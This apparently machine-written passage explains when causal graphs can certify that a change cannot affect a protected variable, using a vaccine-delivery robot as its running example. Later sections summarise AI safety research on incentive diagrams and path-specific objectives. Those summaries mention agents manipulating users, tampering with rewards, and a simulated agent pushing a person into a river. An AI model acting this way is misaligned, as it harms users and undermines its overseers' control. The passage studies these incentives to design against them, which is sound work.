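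Otherwise, somebody has to produce the missing values. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a mechanism that seems to change is often a fixed one observed over a narrow range, which describes the breaker well. Their agent learns a set of graphs, each triggered by a hidden state, and intervenes on its surroundings to find the triggers. Near a vaccine refrigerator, such an agent could discover the breaker only by tripping it, so the experiment should use vials of water instead of vaccine and cover the whole range up to 45°C.

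### Influences that vanish at equilibrium

A graph's arrows depend on the period it describes, as well as on the range of values seen. A graph of a system that has settled can lack arrows for influences that operate while the system is settling.

In the earlier refrigerator example, the compressor (M) responds to a thermometer inside the refrigerator. The vaccines' temperature (Y) depends on the corridor's temperature (X) and the compressor through Y = 0.4X − 0.5M, and M rises by Y every minute. If the corridor warms by 10 degrees and the compressor has enough capacity, the vaccines jump to 4 degrees above their usual temperature, and the excess then halves every minute.

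Blom and Mooij (2021) call this perfect adaptation in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*. They build a graph of the settled system using a method from the economist Herbert Simon, which finds the order in which the equilibrium equations determine the variables.

1. At equilibrium, M has stopped changing, so Y = 0. This equation contains only Y and therefore determines it.
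2. The other equation, Y = 0.4X − 0.5M, contains X, Y and M. X comes from outside and the first equation has already determined Y, so this one determines M.

The graph X→M←Y has no directed path from X to Y. That is correct if the question is whether a lasting change in the corridor has a lasting effect on the vaccines.

The same graph is misleading about the compressor, because it has no path from M to Y either. If the compressor fails, M = 0 replaces the rule that adjusts M, and the equation Y = 0, which came from that rule, no longer holds. When we work out the order again, M is determined first and then Y from X and M, so the new graph has arrows from both X and M into Y.

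Denver Dash pointed out in 2005 that letting a system settle and then intervening on its equilibrium graph can give a different answer from intervening first and then letting the system settle. The second order is what matters for the hospital. Blom and Mooij show that the problem is common in systems with perfect adaptation, and they suggest it may explain why graphs learned from a well-known set of protein measurements disagree with the pathways biologists accept.

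The equilibrium graph can still support a certificate if the robot starts its search from the equation that the state changes. Blom and Mooij explain that changing the numbers in an equation has no effect at equilibrium on variables that cannot be reached from that equation. For example, frost that weakens the compressor's cooling changes only the 0.5 in the second equation, which determines M, and no path leads from that equation to Y. A state that changes which variables an equation contains, as the dead compressor does, requires a new graph.

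Which arrows the graph needs also depends on the protected variable. If warmth does cumulative damage, the hospital should protect the total exposure, which is the sum of Y over time. In the example, the corridor adds 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 degree-minutes to this total, which does not fall when the vaccines cool again. The graph therefore needs a path from X to total exposure, even though the final temperature is unchanged.

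### How far ahead a certificate reaches

A graph of single time steps has the opposite weakness, because it can miss influences that arrive late. Suppose heat leaks from the corridor (C) into the store room's air (S), then into the refrigerator's wall (H) and finally into the vaccines (V), and each stage takes ten minutes. The arrows run from C to S, from S to H and from H to V, each reaching one ten-minute step into the future. To look further ahead, we unroll the graph by copying the variables for every step and drawing the arrows between successive copies. There is no path from the corridor now to the vaccines until we unroll the graph over three steps. A robot that looks only 20 minutes ahead can therefore issue a certificate that is correct for those 20 minutes, even though the vaccines start to warm after 30.

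If the same arrows hold at every step, the robot can cover all later times with a single graph. It draws each variable once and adds an arrow wherever one variable's value can affect another's next value. A directed path from C to V means that C can eventually influence V. With n variables, the shortest such path has at most n − 1 arrows, so if C cannot influence V within n − 1 steps, it cannot do so later. For the four variables here, three steps are enough.

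That shortcut fails when the arrows depend on the state. Suppose the corridor is at 35°C and warms by one degree every ten minutes. The graph for the current state has no arrow from the load to the vaccines, and repeating that graph for a hundred steps would not add one. But the corridor passes 40°C after 50 minutes, and the breaker trips. To certify a longer period, the robot must include the arrows for every value the variables could take during it.

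The reinforcement-learning methods above measure influence over a single step. Hwang and colleagues assume that causes act only from one step to the next, and Seitzer and colleagues leave to future work any influence that passes through several objects. An arm across the room from a cup cannot move the cup in the next step, but it can move closer and pick the cup up later. *When Dependence Disappears* notes that graphs learned with time steps can separate influences that arrive after different delays, but still average over any unrecorded state that reverses an effect. An unrecorded switch between the refrigerator's day and night modes could therefore hide the corridor's influence.

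## States the graph has no variable for

The hospital's graph at least has a variable for the setting C = 45, but it has none for a flooded corridor. The robot can describe the flood only as settings of the variables it has, and that description may leave out the feature of the flood that would spoil the vaccines.

### Four kinds of flood

The words "flooded corridor" can describe very different situations. In the simplest, rainwater has cooled the corridor to 18°C and a caretaker has switched off the air conditioning. The graph can represent this situation because it is a new combination of known values.

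Another flood might come from a burst hot-water pipe. Suppose C is the average of several thermometers along the corridor, and it reads 24°C even though there is scalding water against the store room wall. C is then too coarse to show the important difference in temperature at the wall.

Water might also run under the store room door and reach the refrigerator's plug. To describe that, the graph needs a new variable, the depth of the water.

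Finally, staff might prop the store room door open to let the water drain, which would let corridor air reach the refrigerator. The flood would then have changed a mechanism, because the equation for the vaccines' temperature (V), which used to contain only the weather, would also contain C.

| Flood | What the robot writes | Premise that fails | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool corridor, air conditioning off | C = 18, A = 0 | None, if the arrows hold for this combination | No path |
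| Hot water against one wall | C = 24 | Premise 1: many different states share this setting | No path |
| Water at the refrigerator's plug | C = 18 | Premise 1: the state also sets a variable the graph lacks | No path |
| Store room door propped open | C = 18 | Premise 1: the state changes the equation for V. Premise 3: the arrow C→V is missing | No path |

The result is the same each time because the search uses only the declared graph and the list of variables that the state sets. In that graph, neither C nor the air-conditioning load (A) is an ancestor of V, so any list made up of C and A gives "no path". If the robot can't translate any part of the flood into the graph's variables, its list is empty. No directed path starts from an empty list, so the program clears the flood without having described any of it.

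An engineer can often repair the graph for a changed mechanism by adding a variable, here D for whether the door is open. She needs to draw C→V as well as D→V. If the door is already open when the robot considers a hot corridor, the robot searches from C, and without C→V it will miss the danger.

### Total cholesterol and its two components

A coarse variable can mislead even a careful experimenter. Spirtes and Scheines show this with a simplified medical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. In the example, HDL also causes an illness called Disease 1, and LDL causes another called Disease 2. The paper's invented probabilities imply the following.

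| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease | Risk of Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48 percent | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| High | Low | Medium | 12 percent | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| Low | High | Medium | 32 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| High | High | High | 8 percent | 30 percent | 90 percent |

About 48 percent of the population has heart disease. A drug that sets total cholesterol to medium could lower that risk to 10 percent or raise it to 80 percent, depending on which component it changes. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial does not resolve the ambiguity. A trial of a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL would find a risk of 10 percent, but its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could raise the risk to 80 percent.

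The example also yields a false no-influence certificate. Suppose researchers record total cholesterol and the three diseases, but not HDL or LDL. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent in the whole population. But among people with medium cholesterol, 29 percent of those with Disease 2 also have Disease 1, compared with 60 percent of those without it. In the heater example, the same pattern showed that the corridor was not an ancestor of the vaccines, so a program would conclude that total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. Yet the only way to make the total high is to make both components high, and that puts the risk of Disease 1 at 90 percent, compared with 34 percent in the population.

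Spirtes and Scheines consider what a program should output when a manipulation may be ambiguous. It could give the whole range of possible effects, weight them by prior probabilities, or return "can't tell". Giving a single value from the range would be misleading. They then list the program's output for each of the 12 ordered pairs of recorded variables. If it assumes that no manipulation is ambiguous, it returns "none" for six pairs. If it allows for ambiguity, it returns "none" for only two and "can't tell" for the other ten. Allowing for ambiguity therefore removes two false "none" verdicts, about the effects of total cholesterol on Diseases 1 and 2, and two true ones, about the effects of heart disease on those diseases.

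In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total. The data then contain more independences, and the program recovers both true verdicts: setting the total now has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on Disease 1 is still indefinite. Similarly, the corridor's average temperature may be good enough for predicting the air-conditioning load but too coarse for predicting the vaccines' temperature.

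### Averages and other aggregates

Suppose N is the temperature at the end of the corridor next to the store room, S is the temperature at the far end, and C is their average. Only N affects the vaccines. An average of 28°C could mean 20°C next to the store room and 36°C at the far end, or the reverse.

Raising the average can even cool the vaccines. If N falls from 30°C to 24°C while S rises from 22°C to 32°C, C rises from 26°C to 28°C. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) argues that aggregated treatments are hard to interpret because of comparisons like this one, in which two values of the aggregate represent mismatched sets of components.

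Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) show in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that how someone sets the components can also determine whether the relation between two aggregates is confounded. They argue that using only aggregates free of this ambiguity is impractical.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example in which the direction of influence depends on the available actions. The graph has four variables and two arrows, X₁→Y₁ and Y₂→X₂. Let X be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Someone who can change X only through X₁ will find that X affects Y, while someone who can change it only through X₂ will find that it does not. Likewise, changing Y through Y₂ affects X, but changing it through Y₁ does not. A certificate that X cannot affect Y, if based on experiments with X₂, would be wrong for any state that changes X₁.

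We could try to remove the ambiguity by assuming that the components take their usual mix of values for that aggregate. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) raises two objections to defining an intervention this way. The definition leaves the usual causes of the components in place, so we can mistake a hidden common cause for an effect. There may also be no usual mix for a value outside the data. The hospital has no record of how heat spreads along a corridor with an average temperature of 45°C, so the robot cannot assume that heat will spread as it does at 25°C.

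Premise 1 also requires that a state change nothing else, and whether a state meets this requirement depends on the list of variables. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes describes two particles first by their positions and then by two weighted sums of those positions. Moving one particle changes one position but both sums. An engineer could describe the corridor's temperature by its average and the difference between its ends. A blower at one end changes both, so a robot that writes only the new average leaves out part of the state. If the graph has only the average, the robot cannot supply the missing part, because the average does not determine the temperature at each end.

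### The condition for a sound certificate

Let s be a detailed description of a state, including everything about the corridor that could matter, and let τ(s) be the setting of graph variables into which the robot translates it. Many detailed states can share one setting x. The certificate for x is sound if

for every possible s with τ(s) = x, and for every background condition u, Y has the same value with s as without it.

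The search gives the same answer for all such states, so if even one of them changes Y, the robot cannot issue a certificate for x. For example, a cool, dry corridor and one with water at the refrigerator's plug may both translate to C = 18. To clear either corridor, the robot needs more information than C.

Research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one, uses a similar condition. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls it the abstract invariance condition. It requires detailed interventions that translate to the same coarse intervention to have the same effects. The certificate covers only effects on the protected variable, but requires them to be zero, not just equal. The paper also defines a type of abstraction that can answer causal questions when the invariance condition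 fails. A well-defined answer about the coarse variable would still not be enough to protect the vaccines, because the robot has to clear whichever detailed state occurs.

Rather than examine every detailed state, the engineer can list the features that the translation omits or mixes together, add each to the graph with its arrows, and look for a directed path from it to V. If neither those features nor the variables that x sets have a directed path to V, the substitution proof applies to all the detailed states. For the average temperature, the features are N and S, and the path from N to V rules out a certificate. For the flood, they include the water's depth and temperature and whatever the staff do in response.

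### When an encoder does the translating

A robot with a camera usually uses an encoder for this translation. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, and it learns from examples which differences between images to keep. If its training images all show dry corridors, its training doesn't reward it for recording water, and a flooded floor may get the same numbers as a freshly polished one. If so, the robot searches the graph as if the corridor were clean and cool, and finds no path to the protected variable.

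*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how this happens. A network learned to recognise six kinds of object in small photographs, using 384 internal numbers for each photograph. The researchers then showed it four kinds it had never seen. The network had learned to move the familiar kinds away from the centre of the space that those numbers define. Most of the unfamiliar photographs stayed near the centre, but many fell inside the clusters of familiar ones, where it was impossible to tell from the learned numbers that they were new. Dietterich explains that a network learns only the features that its training task requires. He suggests training on much broader data, so that the network has features to describe even objects it has never seen.

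Simpler summaries can fail in the same way. Scientists often reduce many measurements to their first principal component, the combination that varies most. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that if the strongest causal link runs between the second components, a search that keeps only the first components will miss it. In the corridor, the first component might be the average temperature and the second the difference between the two ends. The difference could matter more to the vaccines even though it varies less in the records.

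Once two states have the same code, no later step that uses only the code can distinguish them, however accurate the causal graph is. To detect the flood, a program has to use the original image or another sensor.

### Novelty in the world, the observation and the agent

Whether a flood counts as new depends on who is judging it and what they compare it with. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three types of novelty.

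- World novelty: the actual state differs by more than a chosen threshold from every state the agent has experienced.
- Observation novelty: what the agent's sensors deliver differs by more than a threshold from everything they delivered before.
- Agent novelty: the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a special state reserved for new inputs.

If the robot has only a thermometer, a flood at an ordinary temperature is new in the world but not in the observation. Boult and colleagues call this imperceptible novelty. If a camera shows the water but the encoder gives it the code for a polished floor, the novelty is ignored. By their definition this is not agent novelty, because the agent has matched the observation to a known state, though the wrong one. If a camera fault produces a strange picture of an ordinary corridor, they call it faux novelty.

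They treat harm separately and measure it as regret, which is how much worse the agent does than it could have done. In a simulation, their agent kept a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Changing the strength of gravity or of the pushes over a reasonable range did not affect the agent's performance, even though its internal model was wrong, but adding a sideways force did. So a robot that detects something new has not yet determined whether the vaccines are at risk.

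### How well detectors work

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) adds a novelty detector to agents that use a learned world model. At each step, the model predicts a code for the next image from the agent's history and revises the code when the image arrives. The surprise is the size of this revision, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

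Most detectors need someone to choose a limit on surprise. Zollicoffer and colleagues compute the limit from the model itself by comparing the revised code with two others, one from a model given neither the history nor the image and one from a model given only the image. The limit is the revised code's divergence from the first minus its divergence from the second, which is roughly how much information the image alone provides.

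Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two divergences are 6 and 2 in a familiar corridor. The limit is 4, and a surprise of 0.5 is below it. In an unfamiliar corridor the model can no longer interpret the image properly, so the second divergence might rise to 5 and the surprise to 3. The limit would then be 1, so the detector would raise an alarm.

The researchers tested the detector in video games, grid puzzles and simulated walking and balancing tasks, and changed the rules or the appearance of each. Its false alarm rate was at most 1 percent in every unchanged environment. An earlier method averaged 31 percent in the video games and 28 percent in the simulated movement tasks. The new detector flagged many changes immediately, such as cars becoming invisible. But when the researchers changed the damping of a four-legged robot's joints, the detector took 90 to 113 steps on average to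 flag the change, and its scores were barely better than guessing at telling normal conditions from changed ones.

The detector also flagged normal views that the agent had never had reason to explore. An agent that always crossed a room from left to right had never seen the back of the door and treated it as new. When the researchers trained an agent from both sides, the detector's accuracy in that test rose from 49 to 91 percent.

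For the hospital robot, the more serious limitation is that this detector compares a prediction with what happens. The robot has to judge a state before it occurs, when there is no image to compare. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) applies novelty detection to planning and reports significant benefits, but leaves to later work how those benefits depend on the quality of the world model. A world model with no feature for water cannot predict a flood, so it predicts a dry corridor, which does not look unusual.

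Even a detector that responds to the change may warn too late. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and move a box. They then made the box larger or 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the table's edge or made it slide. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

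Three detectors did well on the usual measure, averaging about a 0.9 chance of scoring a changed moment as more unusual than a normal one. Haider and colleagues then replayed each dangerous episode, stopping the arm earlier each time until the accident no longer happened, to find the last moment at which a warning would have helped. On average, the detectors warned by then in only 52 to 65 percent of the cases that needed a warning, and they raised an alarm in 81 to 85 percent of the cases that did not need one. The researchers had set the threshold so that 99 percent of ordinary moments would not trigger an alarm, so most of the needless alarms came from conditions that were unfamiliar but harmless.

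Dietterich states that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. Premise 1 may therefore be false even if a detector raises no alarm, although an alarm is a good reason to doubt it.

### Adding a variable after a surprise

A learner that discovers its graph is missing a variable can try to add it. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), the learner knows only part of the problem, and an expert who knows all of it can mention variables the learner lacks. The learner adds variables but never removes any, and it changes its existing model as little as the new evidence allows.

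*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes how a learner can use its earlier experience after it discovers a new variable. If the robot learns about water depth today, its old records don't include it. It would be unfair to score a graph that includes water depth on only the new records and compare it with a graph that omits water depth and is scored on all of them. For example, if each record lowers a graph's score by 1, a graph tested on 100 new records scores −100 and one tested on 1,000 records scores −1,000, even if both predict equally well. The learner therefore discards the old records but keeps the relative probabilities it calculated from them, and uses these as its starting beliefs about the larger set of possible graphs. If the robot was already confident that the weather affects the vaccines, it remains confident.

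Those old beliefs contain no evidence about arrows from the new variable, because the learner had never observed it. So after adding water depth, the engineer should treat the arrow from water depth to V as uncertain and draw it.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies how an agent should revise its causal beliefs when something happens that it had considered impossible. The agent assigns probabilities to several causal models. If an observation has probability zero under all of them, the usual rule for updating would divide zero by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a second set of beliefs for that case, and more sets in reserve. A robot that was certain that corridor floods were harmless could then respond to spoiled vaccines by switching to models in which water can affect them. But the models only use variables and values from a fixed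 list, so this works only if someone has already included water in that list.

An agent also won't revise a wrong belief until the belief leads to a surprise. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so they never discover their mistake. A robot that always refuses wet floors because it wrongly considers them dangerous won't find out either. If it wrongly considers floods harmless, it will eventually discover the error, but only by spoiling vaccines.

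### A third verdict

A program that can answer only "path" or "no path" must give one of these answers even for a state it cannot represent, and its search returns "no path" by default. A third verdict, "not covered by the graph", would stop the robot from taking a state's absence from the graph as evidence that the state is safe. This verdict would correspond to the "can't tell" of Spirtes and Scheines and the special state that Boult and colleagues reserve for new inputs.

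The robot should return the third verdict when the translation drops a feature of the state that nobody has ruled out as a cause of V, when a coarse setting includes some detailed states that could affect V, when the state may have changed an equation, or when a novelty detector raises an alarm. If the search finds a directed path, the robot already has a reason to refuse and does not need the third verdict.

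The drawback is needless refusals. Suppose that out of 10,000 corridor states, 9,900 are familiar and harmless, 90 are unfamiliar but harmless, and 10 are unfamiliar and dangerous, and that the detector raises an alarm for 1 percent of the familiar states, 80 percent of the unfamiliar harmless ones and 60 percent of the dangerous ones. Zollicoffer and colleagues and Haider and colleagues found similar rates, though on different tasks. The robot would refuse 99 + 72 = 171 harmless states to catch 6 dangerous ones, and it would still miss 4. Staff who see about 28 false alarms for every real one may start to override them.

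A stricter rule would miss fewer dangers but refuse even more often. Haider and colleagues describe the strictest rule, which treats everything not encountered in training as unknown. It allows firm guarantees but no generalisation. If temperatures were measured to a tenth of a degree, the robot would refuse a corridor at 24.3°C because the records contain only 24.2°C and 24.4°C.

Refusing isn't always safe either. In the robot arm experiments, stopping early enough would have prevented 151 of the 198 dangerous events, but only 27 of the 68 involving the sliding box, which kept moving after the arm stopped. A hospital robot carrying vaccines may let them get too warm if it halts in a flooded corridor. The third verdict therefore needs a suitable response, such as calling a nurse or taking another route.

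The engineer can avoid some refusals without listing every kind of flood. She can add one variable, U, for everything about the corridor that the other variables leave out, and draw an arrow from U to whatever it might affect. If the refrigerator shares a wall, a door or a circuit with the corridor, U needs an arrow to V, and the robot cannot clear a flood. If the vaccines are in another building with its own power supply, she may be able to show that nothing in the corridor can affect them by any route, including water, heat, electricity and the actions of staff. If she can, U has no directed path to V, and the robot can clear a flooded corridor even though its graph has no variable for water.

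## Use in AI systems: incentive diagrams and learned world models

The robot also has to judge the effects of its own actions, which can warm the vaccines just as a flood can. AI safety researchers apply the path test to the decisions of AI systems, but they usually ask whether a system could score better by changing a protected variable. Showing that it could not is weaker than a no-influence certificate, because a system can change the variable without improving its score.

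### Decisions and utilities in the graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two extra kinds of variable, decisions and utilities. A decision is a variable that the AI system, called the agent, sets. A utility is a number that the agent is supposed to maximize. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. The decision has no structural equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that turns observations into decisions. An optimal policy gives the highest expected utility.

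Suppose the hospital robot can switch on a blower (D = 1) to dry a wet floor. Its utility (U) is the number of deliveries it makes that day, and a dry floor (F) lets it make more. The blower also heats the corridor (C), which in this building warms the vaccines (V). The diagram has the paths D→F→U and D→C→V.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a program that chooses which posts to show a user and whose utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want the program to choose posts that suit the user's interests, without changing the user's opinions to make clicks more predictable.

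### The criterion and its proof

To find out whether an agent uses a variable X as a means, we suppose that it follows an optimal policy but give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. If this changes the expected utility, given what the agent observes, and does so for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, with o for the observations, the condition is

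E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The robot's best decision is to switch on the blower. It has a control incentive on the floor, because it would make fewer deliveries if the floor were as wet as it would have been without the blower. It has no control incentive on the vaccines, because keeping them at the temperature they would have had without the blower would not change the number of deliveries.

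Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

1. If no directed path runs from D to X, the decision cannot change X. X_d then equals X under every background condition, and substituting one for the other changes nothing.
2. If no directed path runs from X to U, changing X cannot change the utility.
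3. In both cases the utility stays the same under every background condition, so its expected value does too.

Steps 1 and 2 both use Galles and Pearl's result about missing directed paths, so they need the same premises as the certificate. A path from D through X to U shows only that an incentive is possible. X is useful to the agent if the equations make each variable on the path copy the one before it, but X may be useless under other equations on the same graph.

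An agent needs both halves of the path to have a control incentive, but only the first half to have an influence.

| Path from D to V | Path from V to U | Control incentive on V | Influence on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | None | None |
| Yes | No | None | Possible |
| Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible |

Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive to control any variable that affected its objective, even if its decision could not affect that variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no way to do so. In their example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance.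 Student illness also affects attendance, but the decision does not affect illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it.

Fairness researchers use a missing path in the opposite direction, from a sensitive attribute to the decision. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a university program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, so a path runs from race to the prediction. Gender adds nothing to the prediction in this example, so an optimal policy can ignore it. If the university stops the program from seeing the school, no path from race to the prediction remains. Everitt and colleagues warn that another input might unexpectedly correlate with race and give the program the same information by a route missing from the diagram.

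### Two diagrams with the same probabilities

Data on an agent's behaviour may not be enough to tell which diagram is right. Everitt and colleagues give an example, and Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), supplies its equations. The agent chooses D = 0 or D = 1, and X copies D. One diagram has arrows from both D and X to the utility, and the other has only the arrow from D.

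| | With the arrow X→U | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for the utility | U = X + D | U = 2D |
| U when D = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U when D = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| U when D = 1 and someone sets X to 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both diagrams give the same probabilities for D, X and U under every policy. If the true equation is U = X + D, the agent has a control incentive on X, and only the diagram with X→U shows it. Under some earlier definitions of a causal influence diagram, either diagram is correct.

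A program that learned the graph from logs would leave out X→U, because X does not help predict U once D is known. This failure of faithfulness occurs because X copies D exactly. Finding the edge requires an experiment that sets X separately from D, since neither a longer log nor an experiment that changed only D would reveal it.

### Training an agent to ignore a delicate variable

When a diagram shows an unwanted incentive, designers can try to remove it by changing what the agent maximises. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose doing this for "delicate" variables in the agent's surroundings. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since ranking them to reward some over others may be unethical.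 The market price of an asset may be another, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

Their method calculates the reward as if the agent's action had not affected the delicate variables, Z.

1. The designers choose a default action or policy.
2. They estimate how Z would develop under that default.
3. For each action the agent considers, they calculate the reward using the action's effects on everything else, but with Z taking the values from step 2.
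4. They train the agent to maximise this reward.

The graph used in the calculation has no directed path from the action to Z. The criterion therefore implies that an agent optimal for the new reward has no control incentive on Z.

Step 2 describes what would happen under the default, which does not occur if the agent takes a different action. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the required quantity without further assumptions. A simulator can calculate it by running the same situation under the default. Without a simulator, designers can use a rule for how Z normally changes or keep Z fixed at its starting value.

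Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a small simulation where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The person's position is the delicate variable, so the new reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing no longer increases the reward, and the agent takes the long route.

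The agent still responds if the person's position changes for some other reason. In another version, the agent had a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short route. Its average reward was 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each push, the average would have been 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. Designers could have added the penalty in this simulation, but the method is meant for cases where they cannot say what the penalty should be.

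### Influence without an incentive

Removing the control incentive on a variable does not stop the agent from influencing it. The hospital robot has no control incentive on the vaccines' temperature, but it switches on the blower to make more deliveries, and the blower warms the vaccines. Applying Farquhar and colleagues' method to the vaccines' temperature would change nothing, because the number of deliveries does not depend on it.

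Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment shows the same problem in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks earned a reward for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and users grew more interested in the kinds of article they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but left the networks free to make users more likely to return.

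Over 2,000 steps, preferences drifted less with the new reward than with the ordinary one, and the recommendations were about as accurate. The calculation added less than 15 percent to the training time. Preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. An accurate network shows people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that strengthens their preferences whether or not the network is rewarded for the change.

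For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest political beliefs might be fairly stable, but they consider stability hard to prove. The vaccines are not stable in this sense, since an ordinary blower can spoil them.

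Carey defines a separate impact incentive to cover side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable, on average, by more than a chosen amount from where a baseline policy would leave it. The agent does not have to benefit from the change. For example, if people already prefer persuasive videos, a program that only maximizes clicks will show them those videos and change their views as a side effect. A no-influence certificate for the decision would rule out such an impact, but the absence of a control incentive does not.

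### Carey's assessment

Carey considers incentive diagrams a success as a way of organising research. They give researchers a common way to describe worries that AI systems might manipulate users, tamper with their own rewards or make self-fulfilling predictions. In each case, the agent has a control incentive on something that its designers want it to leave alone. Several remedies that researchers had proposed separately are versions of Farquhar and colleagues' method. Other researchers have used the diagrams to study unfairness and deception.

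He calls the diagrams' use in designing safe AI a partial success. When he wrote in 2024, only a handful of later studies had tried to turn the definitions into practical tools. To remove an incentive to manipulate users, designers need to know either how the agent expects to change people's preferences or how those preferences would develop naturally. Most leading AI systems did not use causal models, and data about users can be expensive. The redesigned system may also perform worse than the original.

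The criterion also shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. Measuring its strength requires comparing the outcomes of two decisions in the same case, but only one of them occurs. Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive diagrams where they help, instead of developing new definitions and then looking for applications.

### What capable agents must have learned

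Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers must know the causal relationships before they can use the criterion. They say this is less of a problem because many of those relationships follow from the design of the agent and its objective. But designers can be wrong about which parts of a system are separate. If engineers assume that several agents are isolated when the agents can exchange messages, a graph drawn from that assumption will lack the arrows between them.

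Another possible source of the causal graph is the agent itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal graph if it keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change. These changes can set or shift any of the variables, alone or in random mixtures. If the agent's decisions are optimal after every such change, in almost all cases those decisions are enough to reconstruct the graph and the probabilities for all ancestors of the utility.

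The reconstruction relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. In the underground store room, the vaccines get too warm with probability 0.092 when the corridor is hot and 0.028 when it is ordinary. An agent forecasts "warm" or "cool" and scores 1 if it is right. Researchers tell it that they will warm the vaccines themselves with probability p and otherwise leave them alone. If they set the corridor to hot, the probability of warm vaccines is p + (1 − p) × 0.092, which reaches one half when p is 0.449. In an ordinary corridor, it reaches one half when p is 0.486. An optimal agent changes its forecast at a different value of p in each case, which shows that the corridor affects the vaccines.

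A slightly worse agent might change its forecast at p = 0.47 in both cases. Its expected score would never be more than 0.04 below the best possible, but its decisions would not show that the corridor matters. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the reconstructed probabilities shrinks as decisions improve, and they note that the graph may lack arrows for weak effects. Those missing arrows could make a certificate false.

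The theorem covers only ancestors of the utility, which leaves a larger gap for protected variables. The delivery robot's utility does not depend on the vaccines, so the robot could make perfect decisions under every change without having learned anything about what warms them. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an agent has learned what influences the variables it can affect without having a control incentive on them.

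The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment. A forecast meets this condition, but switching on a blower to dry the floor does not. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result to such cases. The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced systems, much as the measure-zero argument for faithfulness does. For example, if a variable changes only how widely the utility varies, and not its average, it never changes the best decision, so the agent's decisions give no evidence of it. Richens and Everitt add that introducing new variables is not naturally a change of the kind they consider, so the theorem does not cover a flood if the graph has no variable for water.

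### Models of what actions do

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Here the agent can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The researchers offer it choices between two goals, and each choice shows which one it treats as more achievable. From these choices they estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

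√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

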